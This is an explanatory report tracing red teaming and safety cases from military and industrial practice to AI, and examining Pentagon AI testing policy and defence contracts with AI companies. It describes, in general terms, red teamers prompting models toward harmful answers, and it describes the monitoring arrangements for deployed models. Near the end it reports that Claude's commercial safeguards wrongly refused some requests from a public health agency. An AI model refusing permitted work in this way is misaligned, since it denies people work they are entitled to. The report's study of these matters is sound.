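Armies practised against simulated enemies long before the term "red team" existed. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the idea to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) traces the colour red to the Soviet Union instead.

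In the mid-1950s the RAND Corporation, a research organisation funded by the US Air Force, produced two rival versions of a "Cold War Game". *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of the games, describes how RAND's mathematicians reduced world politics to quantities such as crop yields and military forces. A hydrogen bomb killed between 15% and 40% of a country's population, according to a fixed table. Players readily used nuclear weapons. In one round the United States and the Soviet Union began by bombing each other, and the player for the Middle East then occupied both.

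RAND's social scientists thought this design was ridiculous and built their own game, which they played four times in 1955 and 1956. Area specialists played the Soviet government and had to act as they judged Moscow would. The American team could try any strategy, because the game was meant to test American strategies. Teams sent their moves secretly to referees, who could leak them or pass on false information. For the last round, three senior State Department officers joined RAND's staff for a month of nearly full-time play.

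In one game the Soviet team modernised its forces but avoided dramatic aggression. This divided the NATO players, who became reluctant to pay for new weapons. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of the four games, and players reported a crushing sense of responsibility. According to the history, the game's realism led to this restraint. That is plausible, but the two games also had different rules and players.

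The social scientists remained on the fringes at RAND, so their findings had little effect there, but their war-gaming method attracted interest elsewhere. One of them took leave to run a game at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and by 1958 the State Department was considering the technique for training diplomats. War-gaming's spread to civilian institutions is therefore documented, but it spread as a way to teach and study foreign policy, not to check whether a product was safe.

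### What the Pentagon did with the findings

Later red teams tested weapons and plans. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report by outside advisers to the Pentagon, called the department's record with red teams "mixed at best".

The US Navy had one of the better red teams. From the early 1970s, it looked for ways the Soviet Union might find and threaten American ballistic missile submarines. It considered whatever was physically and operationally possible, and it had access to the details of the submarine programme. It reported to a senior official outside that programme who had the power to correct problems.

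A missile defence project used red teams, each made up of about six young officers and civilian officials with recent engineering degrees and no classified information about the system. They built countermeasures using commercial electronics and standard machine tools, and several of these worked in flight tests. The board could not tell whether the results had much effect on the missile defence programme.

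In Millennium Challenge, a 2002 military experiment, the man playing the enemy commander raised concerns about how it was run. The organisers had promised him some freedom of action, but the board found that they had orchestrated events so closely that he had none.

The Air Force's red team counted itself successful when its data changed a development plan or a purchase. This is a good standard for AI companies too, because a red team can find a serious flaw without anyone changing the product.

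### Tiger teams and paid hackers

Attacks on military computers had clearer consequences. Van Vleck's *B2 Security Evaluation* describes a test of a Defense Intelligence Agency computer system that began in July 1971. The agency wanted to use the system for information at several levels of secrecy and had already run its own extensive tests. Teams from across the intelligence agencies then broke in and controlled the system from a distant terminal. It was never certified for the use the agency had wanted.

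Roger Schell and Paul Karger of the Air Force also attacked the Multics operating system and found weaknesses in its hardware and software. The developers concluded that fixing flaws one by one could never guarantee that none remained, and that they needed a proof as well as comprehensive tests. Engineers designed a smaller security core, but it never became part of the product.

Every Multics system, including those civilian customers received, came with the secrecy labels the Air Force had asked for, because the Air Force wanted an ordinary commercial product, which would be cheaper than a special military one. But all files and users had the lowest level by default, so the labels restricted nobody until a customer changed the settings.

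People called such groups of attackers "tiger teams". *A Brief History of Penetration Testing*, a blog post, dates the name to the 1970s, while Majumdar and colleagues associate it with the 1990s. They credit the National Security Agency with pioneering red teams for classified systems in the 1980s, but the 1971 test shows that the practice is older.

In commercial penetration testing, a company pays people to break into its systems and report how they did it. Some of these testers came from the hacker underground. Goerzen and Coleman's *Wearing Many Hats* describes how hackers in the 1990s established themselves as employable experts, partly by publishing the flaws they found. According to the same pair's *Anti Security*, this publicity shamed software companies into fixing their products. A military red team could hardly work that way, and the Defense Science Board listed leaks among the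 typical causes of red team failure. Civilian penetration testing therefore owes something to defence, but also a good deal to hackers who had to find their own way to get companies to act.

### From networks to chatbots

AI red teaming borrowed explicitly from cybersecurity and military practice. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) described red teaming as a common tool in both fields and suggested using it on AI. It also asked how to make sure people learned from the results.

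Majumdar and colleagues write that when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI knew about red teaming unless they had worked in the military or in cybersecurity. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red teaming exercise yet.

The adversaries are now often a company's own employees, or volunteers at events like this one. They write prompts to make a model give harmful or incorrect answers, and developers use the successful ones to adjust its safeguards. Majumdar and colleagues report that most of this testing is in English, and that most employee red teamers know little about law, ethics or other cultures. Such a team could easily miss a dangerous answer in Hausa, or bad advice that only a lawyer would recognise.

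A red team in cybersecurity tests a whole organisation, including whether its staff notice an attack and respond well. AI red teams mostly test the model. Khlaaf and West therefore think "stress testing" would be a better name. That name would place the practice closer to Carnegie Mellon's work on robots than to an attack on a military network. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) proposes treating AI red teaming as a specialised form of cyber red teaming, so that testers also examine the ordinary software around a model. The need for this proposal is evidence that AI companies have adopted only part of cyber red teaming.

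Military cyber red teaming is also more formal than AI red teaming. The DoD Office of Inspector General describes the Pentagon's cyber red teams as certified and accredited, and it has audited whether anyone corrected the weaknesses they found. AI red teaming has no agreed scope, structure or criteria for judging results. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) suggests that organisers begin with basic questions, such as what they are testing, which threat they have in mind and what would count as success.

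Majumdar and colleagues also want red teams to start before development, when they can still ask whether a problem needs AI at all. Companies tend to bring them in to test something already built. The Defense Science Board complained of a similar delay at the Pentagon, where officials often called in red teams only after major problems had appeared.

AI red teaming comes partly from defence. The transfer of the name and basic idea is documented, but the Navy's arrangement, in which an outside official could act on the findings, did not carry over. A US government order once required companies to share the results of all their red-team safety tests, but the government has since rescinded it.

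### Safety cases began with reactors

Safety cases moved from civilian industry into defence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates their formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Britain required them for offshore oil and gas after Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha platform disaster. Sujan et al. (2016) describe how operators in such industries submit a safety case to a regulator, which uses it to judge whether they are managing their risks properly. The operator has to argue that it is doing so and can't just tick off the regulator's rules.

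The military rules behind Britain's best-known safety case date from 2002, according to the consultancy Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*. The armed forces thus took the practice from civilian industry, but defence contributed a widely used definition. Britain's Defence Standard 00-56 calls a safety case a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Koopman and Widen found that UL 4600 later borrowed its definition from a British defence standard.

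### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air, because fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. It exploded six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led a two-year inquiry for the defence secretary and published the results as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

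The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review reproduced in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) reported that the RAF left the whole job to the aircraft's original manufacturers. Nobody at the Nimrod's home base took part, and very few people there knew the document existed. He also reported that officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation, although 40% of the risks were still open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

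The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so the work became a "paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise" (the review, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). The review concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. Nobody can prove that, but an engineer who started by looking for hazards would have had good reason to worry about fuel lines beside a 400-degree pipe in a bay with no fire suppression.

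Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases "invaluable". He wanted the armed forces to call them "risk cases", make them much shorter, and have the services or their regulator write them with help from front-line crews. He also endorsed two University of York researchers' advice to argue that "the risks are controlled", because no system is absolutely safe.

Civilian safety cases had drawn similar complaints. At Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, witnesses criticised auditors who "chase paper trails" and safety cases written by consultants. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, acknowledged a huge debt to Cullen's work. He was speaking to the offshore industry 25 years after Piper Alpha, so he was bringing a lesson from a military accident back to one of the civilian industries that had used safety cases first.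 More generally, Sujan et al. cite studies that found little evidence of how well safety cases work as a tool for regulators.

An AI company that writes a safety case for its own model is in the same position as the Nimrod's manufacturers. It knows the product well, but it also wants to conclude that the product is safe. Haddon-Cave proposed taking the writing of safety cases away from industry. That would be difficult with AI, because few people outside the companies know the models well enough.

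### The charge of "safety revisionism"

Khlaaf and West, of the AI Now Institute, use the term "safety revisionism" for how AI companies have changed the language of safety engineering. They first object that nobody has agreed how much risk from AI is acceptable. Nuclear engineers work to a limit that regulators and elected politicians helped to set. Starr, who proposed such limits, thought that a technologist's job in a democracy ended with measuring the risk. AI companies both measure the risk and decide whether to accept it. They also promise that their models won't "cause large-scale catastrophe" without defining a catastrophe or giving a probability.

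The companies also assess models without stating what the models will be used for. Khlaaf and West contrast this with aviation, where a regulator approves a particular design against requirements for that kind of aircraft. No regulator certifies vehicles in general. Similarly, a model's score on a set of puzzles is little evidence of whether it can safely help choose military targets.

Finally, they object that probing has replaced hazard analysis. A fault tree starts with a harm, whereas a red teamer starts with the model and tries things. Without a list of hazards, nobody can tell which ones the red team never thought to look for.

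In Khlaaf and West's account, civilian companies are bringing a weakened form of safety practice into defence. They worry most about defence, where they fear that familiar terms will lead military officials to believe that a model meets established standards when it doesn't. They also fear that weaker standards in the armed forces will then become a precedent for civilian uses such as policing and energy.

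They are persuasive about the missing limits and the vague claims. But they rely mostly on companies' policies, which are weaker evidence of how carefully engineers tested any particular model.

### Thirty thousand clean trials

As an example of a proper threshold, Khlaaf and West reproduce the safety integrity levels (SILs), which grade how reliably a protective function must work. The levels come from IEC 61508, a civilian standard rather than a military one. The last column below adds the number of failure-free trials needed to support the least demanding rate in each level.

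| Level | Probability of failing when needed | Reduction in risk | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 times | About 30 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 times | About 300 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 times | About 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 times | About 30,000 |

Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank would reach bursting point once a year without an emergency valve, and the regulator will tolerate one burst every 5,000 years. The valve has to reduce the risk by a factor of 5,000, so it can fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed, or 0.02%, which puts it in SIL 3. The engineer can calculate this only because the regulator has already decided how often a burst is tolerable.

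The number of trials follows from a short calculation. If a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, find the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

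p ≈ 3/n.

A limit of 1 in 10,000 therefore needs 3 ÷ 0.0001 = 30,000 trials without a failure. The same rule produced Hegna's figure of three million tests for a failure rate of one in a million. A single failure would raise the requirement from 30,000 trials to about 47,000.

A developer can put 30,000 prompts to a language model fairly cheaply, but it is much harder to choose prompts that represent what users will ask and to recognise every harmful answer. The limit of one failure in 10,000 requests may also be too generous, because a model that fails at that rate and handles ten million requests a day will fail about 1,000 times a day.

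Red teaming can't supply this failure rate, because red teamers choose their prompts to cause failures. If 50 of 1,000 attacks succeed, that doesn't mean 5% of ordinary conversations will go wrong, since most users aren't attacking the model. The 5% also doesn't predict how often a determined attacker would succeed, since they would keep repeating whatever worked. If all 1,000 attacks fail, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.3%, but only for attacks chosen in the same way, and the next attacker may think of something new. Red teaming is still valuable, because one successful attack disproves a claim that a safeguard always works.

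### Google DeepMind's wording

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models, is a published example to compare with the traditional definition. It includes a safeguard called "safety cases with red-team validation". Khlaaf and West quote the framework's description of this safeguard as "a robustness target set based on a safety case", which takes into account the model's critical capability and deployment context.

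| Traditional safety case | DeepMind's wording | Does it match? |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns a particular system | Concerns a model with a critical capability | Yes |
| States one application and environment | Considers the "deployment context" | Partly |
| Shows that the system meets a limit set beforehand | Uses the safety case to set the target | No |
| Supports its argument with evidence, including hazard analysis | Names red teaming as the means of validation | Partly |

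Khlaaf and West object to using a safety case to set the target, because its purpose is to show that a system meets a limit set beforehand. A company that sets its own target can choose one it expects to meet. They are right that the order matters, but they slightly overstate the point. The engineer with the chemical tank also worked out a target for the valve as part of the safety analysis, which was legitimate because the regulator had set the tolerable frequency of bursts. DeepMind could likewise calculate how robust a safeguard needs to be if someone outside the company had set the overall limit. DeepMind's wording shows what it means by "safety case", but not how good a safety case its engineers would write for a particular model.

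### One model, many uses

Defenders of AI safety cases reply that a general-purpose model can't have one stated use, because its users keep finding new ones. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) makes a related argument. Traditional safety cases assume that a system behaves as specified and that engineers have analysed all its hazards. A large model's abilities and risks emerge from its data and the scale of its training, so developers can't rely on either assumption. They may have to use several, sometimes inconsistent, criteria instead of a single pass-or-fail judgement.

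This is a good reason to adapt the method, but it doesn't remove the need to state a use. The same work concludes that nobody can assess safety separately from the surrounding system and its context, which is close to Khlaaf and West's view.

One solution would be to divide the work between the developer and its customers. A hospital that uses a model to draft discharge letters could write a safety case for that task. The case would list hazards, such as a wrong dose or a missing allergy, and set a limit on errors. The developer's case would cover dangers that don't depend on any one customer, such as help with making a weapon. Hazard analysis can also work for models with broad uses. Khlaaf herself helped write a framework in 2022 for analysing the hazards of language models that write code.

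Another reply is that AI safety cases can set out their claims, evidence and doubts so that critics can check them. The usual notation, "claims, arguments, evidence", is designed for this, and engineers can add "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* lists assessments of confidence and updates throughout a system's life among the features of established safety cases. A developer who recorded serious doubts and revised the document after each retraining would avoid much of what went wrong with the Nimrod. Khlaaf and West accept that the notation is useful for general reasoning, but would not call the result a safety case unless it showed that the system met an agreed limit. Until a regulator or legislature sets that limit, the company that writes the argument also decides whether it is good enough.

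## How does the Pentagon test AI now, and do civilians use its methods?

At the Pentagon, an AI weapon that chooses its own targets generally needs approval from senior officials outside the project before formal development and again before use. Much of the Pentagon's detailed material on testing AI is only advice, and since January 2026 officials have been under orders to put new models into service quickly. Civilians share some of the Pentagon's testing vocabulary and can download its tools, but there is little evidence that they rely on either when deciding whether to release a product.

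### A truck with a gun

The Department of Defense's binding policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). President Trump ordered a rewrite by 3 September 2026, so some of the 2023 wording may have changed. The 2023 edition does not cover unarmed vehicles such as the Army's driverless supply truck. If the Army mounted a gun on the truck, the directive would apply, and the need for senior approval would depend on how the gun worked.

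| Version of the truck | Does the directive apply? | Is senior approval needed? |
|---|---|---|
| No weapon | No | No |
| A soldier selects each target | Yes | No |
| The gun shoots down drones attacking a staffed depot while an operator supervises | Yes | No |
| The gun selects and attacks people without further intervention | Yes | Yes, twice |

The Pentagon's heads of policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the last version of the truck before formal development. It needs a second approval before it enters service, with the head of acquisition replacing the head of research. The Army must apply again if changes to the algorithms, mission, targets or surroundings take the truck outside the original approval, so permission to guard a desert convoy would probably not extend to a city.

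All three armed versions need rigorous testing, including a search for unexpected behaviour. After the first operational tests, any change requires checks that critical safety features still work. If an update let the truck follow another vehicle, testers would have to examine the new mode and might have to repeat the operational tests of the whole truck.

The 2023 edition requires these measures to "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected, whereas the previous edition required them to "ensure" it. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calls this a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, since no finite number of tests can ensure that a neural network will work as expected. The directive leaves officials to set the minimum thresholds for sufficient confidence.

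Software that only recommends targets to a person appears to fall outside the directive, because it is not a weapon. Such software is already important in war. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how US forces used Anthropic's model Claude, through a targeting platform called Maven, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of a campaign against Iran. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole process that leads to a strike as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

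### The guidebook's methods, applied to the truck

The Pentagon's general instruction on testing, DoDI 5000.89, is binding, but the National Academies committee noted in 2023 that it did not discuss AI. DoDM 5000.101, a manual issued in December 2024, covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. For developmental testing, which comes earlier, the most detailed source is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). The guidebook "is not a directive", so testers may choose other methods.

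The guidebook covers military machines that act physically, including the unarmed truck. It recommends that testers join a project while engineers are still writing the requirements. "Avoid people" is too vague to test, so engineers might instead require the truck to stop at least two metres from a crouching person when driving at up to 15 km/h in rain. They would also isolate the driving software from less critical programs, so that a fault in the cargo log couldn't affect the brakes. They would start an assurance case, which resembles a safety case but also includes an argument that the truck can do its job.

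The team would then decide which tests need a real truck. In a live test, soldiers walk around the vehicle. In a virtual test, they use a simulator, and in a constructive test the computer simulates the people as well, so engineers can run thousands of encounters overnight. The team might also try the driving software on a cheaper vehicle first. A separate, binding instruction requires the Pentagon to accredit any simulation for the specific use it will support, so accreditation for driving on dry roads would not cover driving in mud.

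Engineers could plan individual tests with STPA, the hazard analysis method behind PHASE. An automated search could look for conditions in which the system is close to failing, much as VerifAI did for the taxiing aircraft. Other testers would try to deceive the cameras.

During the tests, instruments would record what the software perceived and decided as well as where the truck went. The guidebook calls this "cognitive instrumentation". Suppose the truck stops in front of a crouching soldier because the network has mistaken his shadow for a ditch. An observer would record a pass, but the truck might hit him at noon, when his shadow is much shorter. A run-time monitor could protect people during the tests by stopping the truck before it got too close.

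Finally, the Army could certify the truck for particular tasks, such as carrying supplies on depot roads in daylight, and add night driving after more tests. Testing would continue after delivery because updates and new routes can make earlier results irrelevant.

Some of these methods, such as safety cases, came to the Pentagon from civilian work. The guidebook excludes commercial systems not intended for military use, although it says industry could use most of the advice.

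### A dogfight that changed in the air

Pentagon testers have good reason not to rely on simulation alone. When DARPA tested AI pilots for air combat, one of them easily beat a human in a simulator. DARPA then put such software in a real aircraft, with an experienced test pilot on board who could switch it off and land. Josh Wallin of CNAS told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*) that many of the new behaviours that had excited people in simulation led test pilots to shut the software off.

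The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* gives a slightly different account, in which pilots often intervened too early because they distrusted unfamiliar tactics. It is hard to know which interventions were premature, because once a pilot takes control, no one can see whether the manoeuvre would have worked or ended in a crash.

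In either case, simulation had left out something important. A program's skill in simulated fights is no use if the person responsible for the aircraft won't let it finish the manoeuvre. The designers of the F-16's ground collision system reduced this risk by measuring when pilots would pull up themselves. Wallin's *Safe and Effective* (CNAS, 2025) recommends placing operators with developers early in a project. It also advises developers to weigh the gains from novel tactics against the concerns of the people who will have to test and use them.

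### Expanding the envelope

Flight testers move cautiously from simulation to the real world. An aircraft's envelope is the range of speeds, heights and other conditions in which it can fly safely. O'Connor, a former Air Force flight test engineer, explains in *The Right Stuff for AI* that testers start in the middle of this range, where they trust their predictions most. They taxi slowly, then quickly. The first flight is often just a take-off, a short circuit and a landing. Later flights become more demanding in small steps, and the results determine the limits that ordinary pilots must observe.

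If the Army chose five speeds, four kinds of light, four kinds of weather and five levels of crowding for testing the truck, there would be 5 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 400 combinations. It could instead start with the truck moving at walking pace through an empty yard and change one condition at a time, which would take only 15 tests. That might be enough for the brakes, because stopping distance grows predictably with speed.

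Changing one test condition at a time might not be enough for a neural network. TaxiNet had trouble with the aircraft's shadow only on clear afternoons, so testers who started at noon under cloud and changed only the time or only the weather would have missed the problem. They would need to search combinations of conditions in simulation first, then check the worrying ones with the real vehicle.

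O'Connor accepts that an AI system's envelope is harder to define than an aircraft's, and that it may keep changing if the system learns in use. He suggests building limits into the software, or at least warning operators when they cross one. He proposes flight testing as a model for civilian AI developers, but doesn't identify any company that adopted it.

Applying every crewed-aircraft safety rule to drone tests would be wasteful. A drone carries no crew, so testers can risk losing one over an empty area to learn something. CNAS recommends changing test safety policies to reflect this difference, which could make tests quicker and more informative.

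### Rules without many known cases

Directive 3000.09 dates from 2012, but its senior review was unused for years. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. In FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*, Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official responsible for the policy, later confirmed that this was still true. Either no weapon had met the conditions for review, or officials had waived it, which the deputy defence secretary may do in cases of "urgent military need". Horowitz thought the policy had still established a commitment to human judgement.

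It is less clear what happened after the 2023 revision. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon would not discuss the review of particular weapons. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, Congress has since required the defence secretary to report any waiver to its defence committees within 30 days, with the reason and expected duration. This lets legislators check on the waivers, but the public may still not learn about them.

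Testing also needs people with the authority to insist on it. In 2022 the Air Force put the commander of one of its test units in charge of AI testing, but a National Academies committee found that he couldn't make changes across the service. At the time, nobody below the secretary and the service chiefs could. The committee wanted a general or senior civilian to have that power, along with staff and money.

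CNAS found in 2025 that the Pentagon's AI testing still needed basic improvements. It recommended contracts that require suppliers to disclose which parts of a product use AI, so that testers don't encounter "hidden AI". It also recommended shared, validated simulators, because projects might otherwise build the same tools separately. In its memo, the Federation of American Scientists identified a further problem with the lack of standardised and enforceable safety benchmarks for AI.

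In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut the operational test office to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. Some of its work may well have been redundant, but the 2023 directive also gives the office jobs that matter for AI, including approving test plans for major weapons, judging whether those weapons have met testing standards, and setting rules for collecting data after they enter service. The office now has fewer people to do this work, on systems that need testing more often.

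### Thirty days to field a model

In January 2026 the Pentagon's *AI Acceleration Strategy* told officials to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release. It also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring unless they come from a statute. The board can't waive operational testing of major weapons, because the law requires it, but many of the Pentagon's other testing rules are its own policies, which the board can waive.

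In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered officials to update the weapons directive and review it every year. It also gave the director of national intelligence and the defence secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), 120 days to submit for review standard methods of test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). The deadline was 3 October. The memorandum allows some of the methods to remain unpublished.

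To justify moving faster, the administration says earlier rules delayed adoption and left the armed forces dependent on single suppliers while rivals deployed AI with little regard for oversight. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) also cites rising demand for AI within the security agencies. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine that the enemy will adapt during a war, so an AI system that nobody updates can become worse than having none. He thinks updates may have to arrive within hours or days and that specially trained people in ordinary units might test them.

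Better organisation can also save time. Wallin worries that testers will apply the same process to personnel software as to weapons, which would waste time without making anyone safer. Kapusta and colleagues blame slow adoption partly on uncertainty about the requirements. They expect developers to move faster if they know at the start what evidence they must produce.

Critics fear that the Pentagon will save time by testing less. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to ask Hegseth how he would reduce the risks if a new directive shortened testing. Gallego (2026) was worried about harm to American troops and their allies. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he also warned that an enemy could trigger an accident with a hastily fielded weapon, and that the country hosting American forces might then restrict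 their access to its bases. The privacy campaign group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays only "lip service" to civil liberties.

Kane and Chaudhry are more sympathetic critics. They agree that many of the old barriers had to go, but argue that the Pentagon has not expanded its testing staff and equipment to match. In May 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon increased the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. They also argue that people won't trust a model if nobody has studied how it fails, so rushing the tests could slow adoption. DARPA's dogfighting trials support this, since pilots switched off software they didn't trust.

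They are less fair to the memorandum. They attribute the one-month deadline to it, but the published text does not contain it. They also complain that the memorandum made no office responsible for assurance, although it assigned officials to standardise test methods. They are right that it directed no new money to this work.

Whether 30 days is enough depends on what the Pentagon has already prepared. Suppose a model will summarise intelligence reports, and its users can tolerate at most one serious error in 10,000 summaries. By the calculation used earlier for safety cases, testers need 30,000 summaries without a serious error to be 95% confident that the model meets that limit. If an analyst takes five minutes to check each summary, that is 2,500 hours of work, or about 15 people working full-time for 30 days. A team with a ready set of reports and trained reviewers could manage this, but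 probably not if it first had to decide what counts as a serious error. The result would also apply only to this use of the model.

The Pentagon missed a July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, according to Kane and Chaudhry. But the amount of testing needed is likely to grow. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new command for drones and other autonomous systems is due to begin initial operations by October 2027.

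### TEVV outside the Pentagon

Civilians have more clearly adopted the Pentagon's term TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation) than its testing rules. The US standards institute, NIST, used the term throughout its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023. The four words were already common in civilian engineering, but the defence sector was using the abbreviation by 2015, when a Pentagon working group on autonomy published a plan for TEVV research.

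The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created, may have helped spread the term. In its 2021 report, which the National Academies quote, the commission urged the armed services to create "a TEVV framework and culture" in which testing continues through deployment and maintenance. Congress also ordered NIST's framework in that year's defence act, though as part of a civilian research programme. NIST could therefore plausibly have taken the term from the Pentagon or the commission, but the dates don't prove that it did.

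NIST's framework gives testing a similar purpose. It advises organisations to test AI before deployment and regularly afterwards, involve assessors who did not build the system, and decide whether deployment should proceed. But the framework is voluntary, so the parcel company that bought the driverless truck could follow all, some or none of the advice, and no outside official would have to approve the result. At most, the vocabulary and the idea of continuous testing have transferred to civilian use.

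NIST's work has also influenced defence. Kapusta and colleagues took their definition of an AI system from NIST's framework. The June memorandum tells officials to keep the rules for AI in national security systems as consistent as appropriate with those for civilian agencies. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises proposals by American, Chinese, Indian and European experts. It urges governments to coordinate military testing with civilian standards and tools.

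### The free tools

The Pentagon's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) pays for software that tests AI models, especially those that interpret images, and releases much of it as open source. One tool checks a dataset for problems. Another alters pictures to imitate changes in the camera or its surroundings, so an engineer could see how much blur makes a runway detector start to miss runways. IBM's hardened version of its library of attacks on machine learning is also part of JATIC.

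These tools would be useful to many civilian companies, and some of the suppliers, including IBM, have civilian customers, which makes transfer easy. But as with the GARD tools, there is no well-documented case of a civilian product whose release depended on these tools.

The Pentagon's responsible AI toolkit, published in 2023, takes a project team through questions about risks and directs them to suitable tools. A hospital could use much of it, but some of the advice would be civilian in origin, because the toolkit drew on NIST's framework and a civilian engineering standard for ethical design.

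Joint work with AI companies could bring defence safety practices into civilian products more directly. The June memorandum directs defence and intelligence agencies to partner with willing companies to protect the companies' most advanced models from theft and copying. These partnerships may include joint red-team exercises and security research. If a company fixes a weakness found in such an exercise, it could make the same fix in the version it sells to the public.

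## Do defence contracts change what AI companies do for civilian users?

There is little public evidence that defence contracts change what AI companies do for civilian users. The Pentagon's AI contracts of 2025 and 2026 set terms for military users, and the best-known dispute about them concerned limits a company wanted to place on the military. The clearest example of a safeguard reaching civilian users is a tool that detects questions about nuclear weapons, which came from a voluntary partnership with a different part of the government.

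### The contracts and their public terms

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, though the companies may have received much less (Salem 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". The eight, which did not include Anthropic, were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

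OpenAI has published some of the safety terms of its agreement for classified work. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, its models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, where they might end up controlling a weapon. OpenAI runs its own safety software, including classifiers (programs that sort content into categories, such as harmful and harmless), and does not supply models without safety training. In a March 2026 statement, OpenAI (2026) also listed three "red lines" that bar the Pentagon from using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" score.

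OpenAI says it brought these protections to the Pentagon and does not present them as Pentagon requirements, so they are evidence of an AI company's safety practices entering defence. Their strength is harder to judge. The contract allows use for "all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. The government writes the law and sets the operational requirements, so part of the protection depends on the customer. The classifiers may matter more, because OpenAI can use them to check whether the Pentagon is following the terms.

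OpenAI claimed its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly told staff that OpenAI's safety layer was "safety theater". The two companies compete for the same customers, and which is right can't be determined from the published clauses.

### Two versions of Claude

More is known about Anthropic's arrangements because the company sued the government. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) compares the commercial version of Claude with Claude Gov, a version for national security users.

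| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Detects harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores but can't intervene |
| What Anthropic can see | Activity that its safeguards flag | Neither the prompts nor the risk scores |
| Usage policy in January 2026 | More restrictions | Fewer restrictions; allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection |
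| Uses at issue in the dispute | | Mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, both prohibited by contract |

Civilian users therefore had more safeguards than military ones. That may be reasonable, since an intelligence analyst has legitimate reasons to discuss things that a company might not want its model to discuss with the public. The commercial safeguards had already led the model to refuse some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, in 2025, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix the problem.

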